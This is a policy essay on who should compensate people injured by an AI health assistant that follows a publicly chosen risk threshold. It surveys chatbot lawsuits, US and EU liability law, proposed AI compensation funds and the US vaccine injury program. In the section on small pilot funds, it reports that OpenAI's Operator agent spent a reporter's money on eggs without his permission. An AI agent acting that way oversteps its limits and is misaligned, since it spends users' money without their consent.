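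The last objection, which Tran (2026) raises in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is that state-backed compensation for AI could leave the public with the losses while private firms keep the profits. Private firms drive most AI development, and their products are not clearly public goods in the way vaccines are. Tran makes an exception where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit from it directly.

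That exception builds on Tran's 2025 argument about regulatory sandboxes. A state that designs and supervises an experiment becomes a "co-producer of legal risk", and so has a duty to provide a way to compensate people. Legal exemptions inside the sandbox may also remove claims that injured people would otherwise have had, which gives the state a further reason to compensate them.

Supervision alone seems too weak a basis for a public duty to pay compensation. Governments inspect aircraft and license medicines, often making them safer, without promising to pay for every injury. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act also leaves firms liable when they test systems in its sandboxes. A separate paper, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), suggests requiring those firms to carry insurance that would pay injured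 third parties. A government could therefore have a duty to ensure that a compensation scheme exists without having a duty to fund it.

The co-producer argument is more convincing for a publicly sanctioned rule, because the public body decides which injuries to accept, rather than only supervising, and the developer cannot overrule it. If the developer had to pay for all these injuries, the public could choose the threshold that saved taxpayers the most money without paying for the harm. Public funding puts the savings and the cost of the injuries in the same budget.

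### Who should pay for the 30, and what about the 20?

The public has the strongest reason to pay for the 30 rule harms because it chose the rule and, at least where hospitals are publicly funded, received much of the benefit. The sacrifice doctrines, Michelman's test and the co-producer argument all support public payment, although the sacrifice doctrines offer weaker support when nobody has to use the assistant. None of them establishes that the 30 have as clear a right to compensation as the cabin owner. The case for paying them rests mainly on sharing the cost of a public decision fairly when this can be done cheaply.

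The developer should contribute if it gains from the higher threshold, as it would if, for example, an insurer paid it a fee for each hospital visit avoided. The developer would then resemble the shipowner, who saved his own property at someone else's expense. If the developer earns the same under either threshold, that argument largely fails, leaving only Fletcher's, which is subject to the excuse of compulsion. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not support payment by either.

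The 20 people with residual harms have a weaker claim, because most of the reasons for paying the 30 depend on the panel's choice, which did not make the 20 worse off. They could try to challenge an earlier decision instead. If the assistant replaced a telephone service that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital, the decision to introduce the assistant exposed the 20 to a new risk.

There is also a practical argument for paying the other 20. A man with an estimate of 0.11% would receive $500,000, while his neighbour with the same injury and an estimate of 0.09% would receive nothing. The neighbour would find this hard to accept, and both sides might spend a lot of money arguing over small differences between estimates. Paying all 50 would raise the compensation bill from $15 million to $25 million, but the fund would no longer have to separate the 30 from the 20. It would still face disputes,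 because it would have to explain why it paid the 20 and refused someone who had an identical heart attack without opening the assistant.

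## What could a person harmed by a rule-following AI claim today?

The 30 people with rule harms would not need a fund if they could already recover their losses in court. The assistant estimated that one of them, a man, had a 0.15% risk of a heart attack. The estimate was sound, and because it was below the 0.2% threshold, the assistant told him to stay at home. He had a heart attack that night and now wants $500,000 for lasting damage to his heart. Suppose he lives in California, where many people have sued over injuries they blame on chatbots.

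A person harmed by a rule-following AI would have to rely mostly on general injury law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that in October 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Eastland adds that few precedents settle who pays when AI causes harm, or how careful a company must be.

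### The chatbot lawsuits so far

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and inadequate warnings to proceed. The parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were justified (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 later complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general.

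The case closest to the chest-pain example is a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. In another lawsuit, parents blame their daughter's death on a schedule from ChatGPT for reducing her epilepsy medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No American court appears to have decided yet whether a developer is liable for a chatbot's medical advice.

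These plaintiffs all blame a company's choices. Winters alleges that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety, and the attorneys general mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims. The man with the 0.15% estimate cannot blame the developer for choosing a threshold it had to use, so victories in these cases might not help him much.

### Was following the rule careless?

American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the injury it is expected to prevent, a method Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The precaution here is a $500 hospital visit, which at his level of risk prevents $187.50 worth of injury on average. At these invented prices, the developer was not negligent, and would not have been even if it had picked the threshold itself.

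If a jury valued the injury at more than about $1.33 million, the expected benefit of sending him to hospital would exceed $500, and the calculation would favour sending him. The panel's decision would then become the developer's main defence.

He would have no trouble showing that his injury was foreseeable, which negligence law generally requires. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that this requirement is hard to apply to AI because nobody can predict exactly how a model will go wrong. But harms from following a rule are easy to foresee, and the panel expected 30 of them.

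### Was the assistant defective?

Strict product liability applies only to defective products, and it is not settled that a chatbot is a product. The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). According to Mondaq, the ruling left the question open. Google argued in another case that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The chest-pain threshold looks like part of the app's design, but the sentence telling the man to stay at home looks more like expression.

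If the assistant is a product, he can use either of California's two tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suicide case, make this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Many users probably expect a health assistant to catch a heart attack. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and a threshold based on probabilities is unlikely to qualify.

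Under the other test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the man shows that the design caused his injury, the developer has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps him, but the court would weigh much the same costs and injuries as in negligence.

Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The panel recorded one, the 0.1% threshold, which would have sent him to hospital. But the developer could argue that this threshold was not safer overall, because the 80,000 extra visits would have carried their own risks. The man would have a better case if he could show that a competent developer would have estimated his risk more accurately, but then his injury would be a defect harm.

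If the assistant told him only that he could safely stay at home, his best argument may be that it should have disclosed his one-in-667 chance of a heart attack. He would still have to convince the court that he would have gone to hospital if he had known. A developer could largely prevent such claims by showing users their estimated risk.

### Causation and contract terms

Whichever claim he brings, he must prove that going to hospital would probably have prevented the damage. The log can show that the AI would have sent him there under the lower threshold, but he needs other evidence of how well treatment would have worked.

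The developer's terms of use may also limit its liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of negligence claims, partly because patients needed the service and had little power to bargain. A similar waiver in an AI health assistant's terms would be open to the same challenge. A clause requiring private arbitration would be harder to avoid, although Microsoft recently failed to force an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users into arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

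A general disclaimer might not protect the developer either. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. That case involved false summaries, though, and the advice in the chest-pain example was accurate.

### How much protection does public approval give?

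In most American states, complying with a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that the developer should have done more. This makes sense when the regulation sets a minimum that the developer was free to exceed, but less sense when the law fixes the exact threshold, because the developer would be paying damages for following a threshold it was not allowed to change.

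A legislature can instead make compliance with the rules a complete defence. Michigan did this for most claims over federally approved drugs from 1996 until 2024, when its repeal of the law took effect. Congress has also given vaccine makers broad protection from lawsuits and set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

Courts have created a similar defence for government contractors. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine co-pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The court reasoned that military design involves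 a trade-off between safety and combat effectiveness, which juries should not second-guess. The chest-pain threshold also reflects a public trade-off, and 0.2% is a precise specification, but courts may not extend the defence to a civilian health product that the government did not buy.

Preemption is a separate route to the same result. Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, including the state rules under which injured people sue. Two Supreme Court cases on car safety show how much depends on the purpose of the federal rule:

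- In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose between several restraints, so that a mix would reach the roads. The court blocked her claim because it would have undermined that plan.
- In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for one of the rear seats. Regulators had not required the better belt mainly because they doubted it was worth the cost. The court allowed the claim because protecting the manufacturer's choice was not an important aim of the rules.

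A federal regulation that required exactly 0.2% would probably block the man's claim, since the developer could not obey both the regulation and a jury that wanted 0.1%. If the regulation only prohibited thresholds above 0.2%, the developer could have chosen a lower one, so the claim might survive. A state panel cannot preempt its own state's law, so the state legislature would have to write the defence into a statute. A company's own panel would provide no such protection.

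If approval is only evidence, the developer could face claims worth $15 million for the 30 rule harms. Losing a few cases might persuade it to withdraw the assistant, and the public would lose the option it had chosen. If approval is a complete defence, the developer pays nothing and the 30 people harmed have to seek compensation elsewhere. Suing the public body would probably fail too, because the federal government and many states are immune from claims over such policy decisions.

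### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would change developers' liability, but few would help this man. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients, if the developers publish certain information about the model. The bill would not cover an assistant that advises patients directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. That would remove one obstacle for the man, but he would still need to prove a defect.

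The proposals of 2026 also pull in different directions:

- A bipartisan House draft from June would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it would probably survive, but developers could be expected to test this in court.
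- Senate negotiators drafted a duty of care for AI companies that would come with an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care would not obviously help someone injured by a careful developer.
- Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the June draft, proposed the CLAIM Act in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

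House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

### The European Union

EU member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on the market after that date and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Contract terms cannot exclude this liability.

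The man would probably still lose. He would have to show that the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Even if he did, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. A law that fixed the threshold at 0.2% would therefore give the developer a complete defence, but one that set only a minimum standard should not, because the developer could have made the assistant safer without breaking the law.

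The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an injury. This might have helped people harmed by defects, but not someone who could not show that a company was at fault. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to try again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law, while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act gives injured people no general right to damages.

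The centre-right is not entirely united. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law. But people harmed by a rule-following AI could claim compensation under a new law only if it removed the need to prove fault or a defect and limited the compliance defence.

### Strict liability without a fund

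The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would remove most of these obstacles for the largest AI disasters. It treats developing and releasing frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models) as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that the companies profiting from it should bear the cost. People harmed would not need to prove fault or a defect, and the bill includes no defence for following a public rule. It would also override waivers and arbitration clauses, and leave people free to bring other claims.

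This is a serious alternative to a fund. It would cover both rule harms and defect harms, so nobody would have to distinguish between them, though claimants would still have to prove that the AI caused their injuries. Developers would also have a reason to look for ways to reduce both kinds of harm.

But the bill applies only to catastrophic harm. A developer's models would have to kill at least 100 people, substantially injure at least 500, cause more than $1 billion in property damage or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can accumulate over twelve months, so separate small accidents can qualify together. The chest-pain assistant causes 40 rule and defect harms per million conversations, so it would reach 500 if it handled 12.5 million in a year. If it handled only one million, the man would get nothing under the bill, although his injury would be just as bad.

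Even a very popular chest-pain assistant might fall outside the bill, which excludes models built and used only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. The proposed definition of a frontier developer also requires a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill could more easily cover a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain.

Where the bill applied, the developer could seek contributions from other developers that had helped build the model, but not from the public body that picked 0.2% or the taxpayers who saved money as a result.

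## What no-fault schemes have been proposed for AI?

The man with the 0.15% estimate needs a scheme that pays without proof of fault or a defect. Lawyers and policy analysts have proposed several for AI since 2019, mostly because they expect AI to be so opaque, and its supply chains so long, that injured people will be unable to show who made a mistake. He doesn't have that problem, because the log records what happened and nobody made a mistake. A scheme designed for AI accidents in general could leave him out.

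### Universal insurance and industry funds

*Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence* (Yoshikawa, 2020) makes the broadest proposal, modelled on New Zealand's accident scheme. It would cover all accidental injuries, whether or not AI was involved, pay for them from general taxes and abolish injury lawsuits. Safety regulation would have to deter carelessness instead.

Under this plan, nobody would need to prove that an AI system caused an accident. But a heart attack is an illness, so the man's claim would depend on whether the scheme treated bad medical advice as an accident. Taxpayers would pay for the ten harms caused by defects, and a developer with faulty software would lose nothing unless a regulator penalised it.

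*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on deposit guarantee schemes, which repay savers when a bank fails and so help people to trust banks. The AI schemes would compensate people whose lawsuits would have little chance because nobody could have foreseen the injury, or because the case would be too expensive or complex. AI companies would pay into the fund in advance, with riskier companies paying more, and an existing agency in each sector would run it. Anyone who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

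The first trigger excludes the 30 harms caused by the rule, because the panel expected them. The second doesn't fit well either, because the man's lawsuit would probably fail even if it were simple and cheap, since the developer took reasonable care.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also make negligence harder to prove by changing Learned Hand's test so that a developer is negligent only if P × L > B + U. Here P is the probability of injury, L is the size of the loss, B is the cost of the precaution and U is the value to society of AI innovation. In the chest-pain example, a jury currently has to value the injury at more than about $1.33 million before a $500 hospital visit looks worthwhile. If U were $100 per visit avoided, that figure would rise to $1.6 million. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that nobody yet has a method for measuring U. Under their test, more injured people would lose in court,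 and those with foreseeable injuries might not qualify for the fund.

### Funds for crash victims

Self-driving cars have attracted more detailed plans. Pearl (2019), in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, proposed a fund run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each self-driving car, since both benefit from its introduction. The fund would pay full compensation for injuries and deaths but nothing for damaged property. Victims would fill in a simple claim form and waive their right to sue if they accepted an award. Manufacturers that chose to join would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs.

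Pearl's main concern is delay, because she expects courts to spend years, possibly decades, working out how injury law applies to these cars. In the meantime, uncertainty could make insurance so expensive that manufacturers keep the cars off the market. Compensation funds can work much faster. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund eleven days after the attacks, and the official in charge had 120 days to decide each claim and 20 more to pay it.

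The fund was fast, but Pearl notes that claimants could not appeal to a court, and cites criticism that they had almost no chance to be heard. Control of a fund can also be contentious. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP set up its own claims facility, financed it through a $20 billion escrow account and paid the administrator. Critics objected to a culpable company having this role. An AI developer that surveyed its users, chose a threshold and then ran its own compensation fund would face the same objection.

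Pearl's fund would pay a cyclist whether the car malfunctioned or followed a public rule. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would go further and replace lawsuits over automated vehicles with a system similar to workers' compensation, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*. In *Navigating the future*, Totaro and Raso (2025) also argue for a federal victim fund, partly because they think liability could hold the technology back.

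Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, opposes using a fund as a reason to block lawsuits and thinks predictions of mass litigation are exaggerated. Early American cases partly support this view. Haykel reports that manufacturers escaped liability in most of them, and that no US jury held Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot until August 2025. But so many failed claims are also a reason to give victims another way to get compensation.

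### Small pilots and mixed systems

Haykel's proposal covers AI agents, which can do tasks such as shopping without step-by-step instructions. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. Haykel suggests starting with pilot funds for narrow uses like this. A fund for financial agents, for example, could repay unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. A published schedule would set the payment for each type of loss. The claims would provide data for a broader fund.

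He also considers keeping some lawsuits. Twelve US states have no-fault car insurance, which lets people sue over injuries above a certain severity. Copying this for the chest-pain assistant would be a mistake because lasting heart damage is severe, so the 30 people with rule harms would probably have to go to court, where they are likely to lose. A fund that pays them first and later recovers money from careless developers would suit them better.

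Another of Haykel's combinations would give developers immunity from lawsuits only if they accepted outside audits and took part in a compensation fund. A legislature that made compliance with a publicly chosen threshold a complete defence could likewise require developers to contribute to a fund, so that injured people who lost their claims could still be compensated.

### A state-backed scheme for AI trials

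Regulatory sandboxes are supervised trials in which regulators relax some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first one in 2015 for financial technology, and several governments now use them for AI.

Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* compares five sandboxes, run by the European Union, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. The first four leave firms answerable for harm to customers or third parties, while Brazil requires a way to compensate consumers but does not make clear who pays. None of the five commits the state to sharing the cost, and Utah expressly rules it out.

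Tran proposes that the state pay people who can show that they were injured and that the injury is connected to an AI system, without having to prove fault. The scheme would cover systems in a sandbox and could also cover those approved through a sandbox for wider use. It would operate alongside strict liability, so firms could still face claims.

Tran's argument rests partly on the state's own role in creating the risk. Tran also draws on Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett, who argued in 2021 that AI is a new reason for no-fault compensation in health care. If nobody can see how a medical AI reached its advice, an injured patient may be unable to prove that someone breached a duty of care, or that the breach foreseeably caused the injury. Tran adds that small firms, especially in poorer countries, may avoid trials if one claim could ruin them, and that people may trust an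 experiment more if they know they will be compensated if it harms them.

Tran offers no direct evidence for these last two effects, and acknowledges that data on AI sandboxes are scarce and that existing liability rules have "not yet demonstrably impeded innovation". This weakens the case for helping small firms, but not the argument from the state's responsibility, which would hold even if no firm feared a lawsuit.

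| | Who could claim | What triggers payment | Who pays | Can they still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshikawa | Anyone | An accidental injury | Taxpayers | No |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | People harmed by AI | An unforeseeable injury, or a claim too costly or complex to pursue | AI companies | Yes, unless they accept an award |
| Pearl | Victims of self-driving car crashes | Injury or death in a crash | Buyers and sellers of the cars | Yes, unless they accept an award |
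| Haykel | People harmed by AI agents | A type of harm on a published schedule | Mainly AI companies | Sometimes, depending on the design |
| Tran | People harmed by AI from a sandbox | An injury linked to the AI system | The state | Yes |

### Britain's insurer-first law

Britain has already passed a law that makes it easier for people injured by self-driving cars to get compensation. In England and Wales, a person hurt on the road normally claims against a negligent driver, whose compulsory insurance pays. Morgan points out in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that this system fails when a car drives itself, because there is no negligent driver. In such cases, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay the victim directly.

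Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. She has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer pays her the usual damages for such an injury, reduced if her own carelessness contributed. It can then recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as a manufacturer whose sensor failed. She can still sue the manufacturer herself.

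Now suppose the sensor worked and the car did exactly what a public rule required. The insurer still has to pay her, but it can recover the money only from someone who was legally liable for the accident. If nobody was, the insurer bears the cost and will presumably pass it on to owners of self-driving cars through premiums. In effect, Britain has a way to compensate people harmed by rules for self-driving cars, but the public body that chose the rule contributes nothing.

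These insurance provisions came into force in April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. No car appears to be on the list as of December 2026. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to replace the list with an authorisation system, which cannot begin until Parliament approves the Statement of Safety Principles. The same cars would then be subject to both a publicly approved safety standard and the rule that insurers pay first.

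This is the closest existing match to a fund tied to a publicly chosen rule, although nobody has yet tested it on a real claim. The two parts also work independently, so the cyclist would receive the same amount if ministers had set the safety standard without asking Parliament or the public.

### Layers of insurance for larger losses

The damage from an AI disaster could exceed what a single insurer can pay. American nuclear power faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full risk of an accident and companies were reluctant to build reactors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy private insurance, capped at between $50 million and $65 million according to Tran's 2026 paper on cross-border AI harm. The federal government promised to cover losses above that, and Congress set an overall limit on liability. Under later amendments, operators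 could no longer avoid liability for a serious accident by showing that they had been careful. The amendments also replaced most of the government's coverage with payments that all reactor operators must make after such an accident.

Tran's paper also describes an international version, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country's government at least €500 million more, and the member states together at least another €300 million. Victims can claim only against the operator and do not have to prove fault. During the drafting, Germany and Austria resisted making only the operator liable, because this put the whole burden on the operator and could let other negligent parties escape liability.

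AI systems often lack the obvious operator that a nuclear plant has. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. The local company might be too small to pay for a serious injury, and it is unclear what the model's developer would owe. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and poorer countries might not be able to afford their share of the cover. A publicly chosen rule would also impose risks on users abroad who had no say in choosing it.

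*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) adapts the layers for US developers of the most powerful AI models. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophes. A proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI firms share liabilities that one of them could not pay. Each firm would then have a reason to monitor the others, and they might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

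In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose such a mutual for frontier developers. It would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements rather than expert investigations. Their earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cites as a precedent the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick. Trout has a professional interest in the idea, since *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) describes him as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

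A mutual might well make AI safer, but liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. If a developer owes nothing for following the 0.2% threshold, the 30 people would get nothing, however many layers of insurance the developer had.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes changing the underlying law so that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. One reason is that these companies can prevent injuries more cheaply than consumers, whose health insurance premiums do not reflect the AI products they use. This change might give the man a claim, and a mutual could ensure there was money to pay it. But the developer of the chest-pain assistant could try to prevent his injury only by building a more accurate model, not by lowering the threshold.

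### Objections to the funds

Haykel warns that nobody has enough data on AI injuries to set contributions accurately. A fund could run out of money or charge so much that it discouraged useful products. A good public process would reduce this problem by estimating the injuries under each option before choosing one. The chest-pain panel expected 30 rule harms per million conversations, at a cost of $15 million, so a fund could start with that figure and adjust it as claims came in. It would still need separate estimates for defect harms, which the panel did not consider.

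He also worries that the safest developers might leave a voluntary fund to avoid subsidising the others. Contributions would then have to rise, which could drive out more of the safer firms. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer compulsory membership for this reason, while Pearl expects protection from lawsuits to attract enough manufacturers. Compulsory membership seems natural for a publicly chosen rule, since a law that requires every developer to use a threshold could also require them all to join the fund.

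Tran (2026) objects that the public could end up covering losses while private firms keep the profits. This objection applies most directly to taxpayer-funded schemes, including Yoshikawa's. An industry fund avoids this problem but may be unfair to developers, who would pay for the 30 rule harms even though they could not refuse the threshold, while the taxpayers who saved money on hospital visits would pay nothing. Neither arrangement assigns the cost to the party that made the decision.

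None of these proposals makes payment depend on how the rule was chosen. A fund would treat the 30 people the same whether a legislature picked 0.2% after an informed public debate or a developer picked it to please an insurer. Tran's sandbox scheme comes closest, because Tran justifies payment partly by the state's role in designing the trial. But a trial would qualify even if officials and companies had arranged it between themselves. The proposals also don't require anyone to record the rejected option, so a fund would have no basis for separating the 30 from the 20, or for charging the public only for the injuries its own choice caused.

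## What have vaccine injury funds paid, and did they stop the lawsuits?

None of the proposed AI funds has paid a claim, but vaccine funds have paid thousands, many for injuries that resemble rule harms. A government that recommends a vaccine for every child knows that a few will react badly to a properly made dose, and accepts this because the vaccine prevents far more illness than it causes. A child who reacts badly would have escaped the injury without the recommendation. The comparison is imperfect because expert committees usually choose vaccine schedules and the public has little direct say.

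### Why Congress created a fund

The American fund grew out of lawsuits over the whole-cell pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine, which doctors gave to children together with diphtheria and tetanus vaccines in a single shot called DTP. The shot often caused fever, which sometimes brought on seizures. In the late 1970s and 1980s, many parents came to believe that it also caused permanent brain damage. Television programmes, some of them sensationalised, added to the alarm, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF. Two decades later, too late to affect the lawsuits, researchers concluded that many of these children probably had a genetic form of epilepsy.

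According to a later Supreme Court summary, families filed nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. The companies still making vaccines raised their prices.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which protected manufacturers from most lawsuits and created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began taking claims in October 1988. CBS News reports that Senator Ted Kennedy, one of the bill's sponsors, said a compassionate government would help children who were "the victims of an appropriate and rational national policy". His argument is close to the one for paying the 30 people with rule harms in the chest-pain example.

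### One claim, from injection to payment

Suppose a woman develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, nine days after a flu vaccination. The manufacturer has already paid a 75-cent tax on her dose into a trust fund. The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so it is $2.25 for a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. The rate doesn't depend on how often a vaccine injures people.

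She must file a petition against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims before she can sue the manufacturer or the pharmacist for more than $1,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Medical staff at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs the program, review her records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the secretary. One of eight special masters, who act as judges, decides the case without a jury.

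Next, she checks the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptom must appear. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine, the period is three to 42 days. Her symptoms began on day nine, so the special master must presume that the vaccine caused them unless the government proves another cause, such as a recent infection. According to the Department of Justice (2025), Guillain-Barré syndrome and shoulder injuries from vaccination make up a substantial majority of Table cases.

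If her symptoms had begun on day 60, she would have had to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused them. Under the test from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), she would need:

- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
- a logical account of how the vaccination led to the injury in her own case
- a suitable interval between the vaccination and the first symptoms

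The appeals court in *Althen* refused to require support from published medical studies, because it thought Congress had meant to let people win where the science was incomplete. A claimant can therefore succeed before researchers agree that the vaccine can cause the injury. But she will usually need an expert witness, and the government can hire its own to disagree.

If she wins, the fund pays her medical costs and lost earnings without an overall cap, but no punitive damages. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, and would pay her family $250,000 if she died, according to Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*. Congress set these amounts in the 1980s and has never raised them, although prices have nearly tripled.

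The fund also pays her lawyer, and can do so even if she loses, as long as she filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for her claim. The lawyer may not charge her anything extra or take a share of her award.

On paper, the fund does not fully replace lawsuits. Once the court enters judgment, a claimant can accept it and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and sue without the money. She can also withdraw if the special master has not decided within 240 days.

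### What it has paid, and how quickly

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* gives totals up to 1 August 2026. The trust fund balance comes from Rizek and is from 30 November 2025.

| | |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Petitions that led to compensation | 13,310 |
| Petitions dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid to claimants | $5.02 billion |
| Paid in lawyers' fees and costs | $650 million |
| Trust fund balance | $4.70 billion |

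Half of the decided petitions have failed, but the success rate has risen. KFF calculates that 28% succeeded in the ten years to 2015 and 77% in the next ten. Flu vaccines account for much of the increase. The program began covering them in 2005, and they accounted for three quarters of the successful petitions filed between 2006 and 2024. In 2017 the health department added shoulder injuries to the Table, which made claims for them much easier to win.

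Successful claims are very rare relative to vaccinations. The program compensated 11,050 people for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses. HRSA describes this as about one person per million doses, but its figures work out to nearly two.

Vaccines did not necessarily injure everyone who received an award. About 59% of the awards came from settlements, in which the government agreed to pay without accepting that the vaccine was the cause. Both sides may settle because similar claims have succeeded before, or because a hearing would be slow, expensive and risky. The government conceded another 36%, either because the evidence showed that the vaccine was the cause or because the injury fit the Table. Special masters or judges decided only 5% on the evidence or the Table. The $5 billion total therefore does not measure how much harm vaccines do.

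Congress wanted quick decisions, but a petition takes two to three years on average. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) covers 710 settlements between June 2024 and November 2025. The median settlement took 777 days, more than three times the 240 days after which a claimant may leave the program. The fastest took 199 days and the slowest took ten years. Rizek says the program is still faster than other injury litigation, but gives no figures for the comparison.

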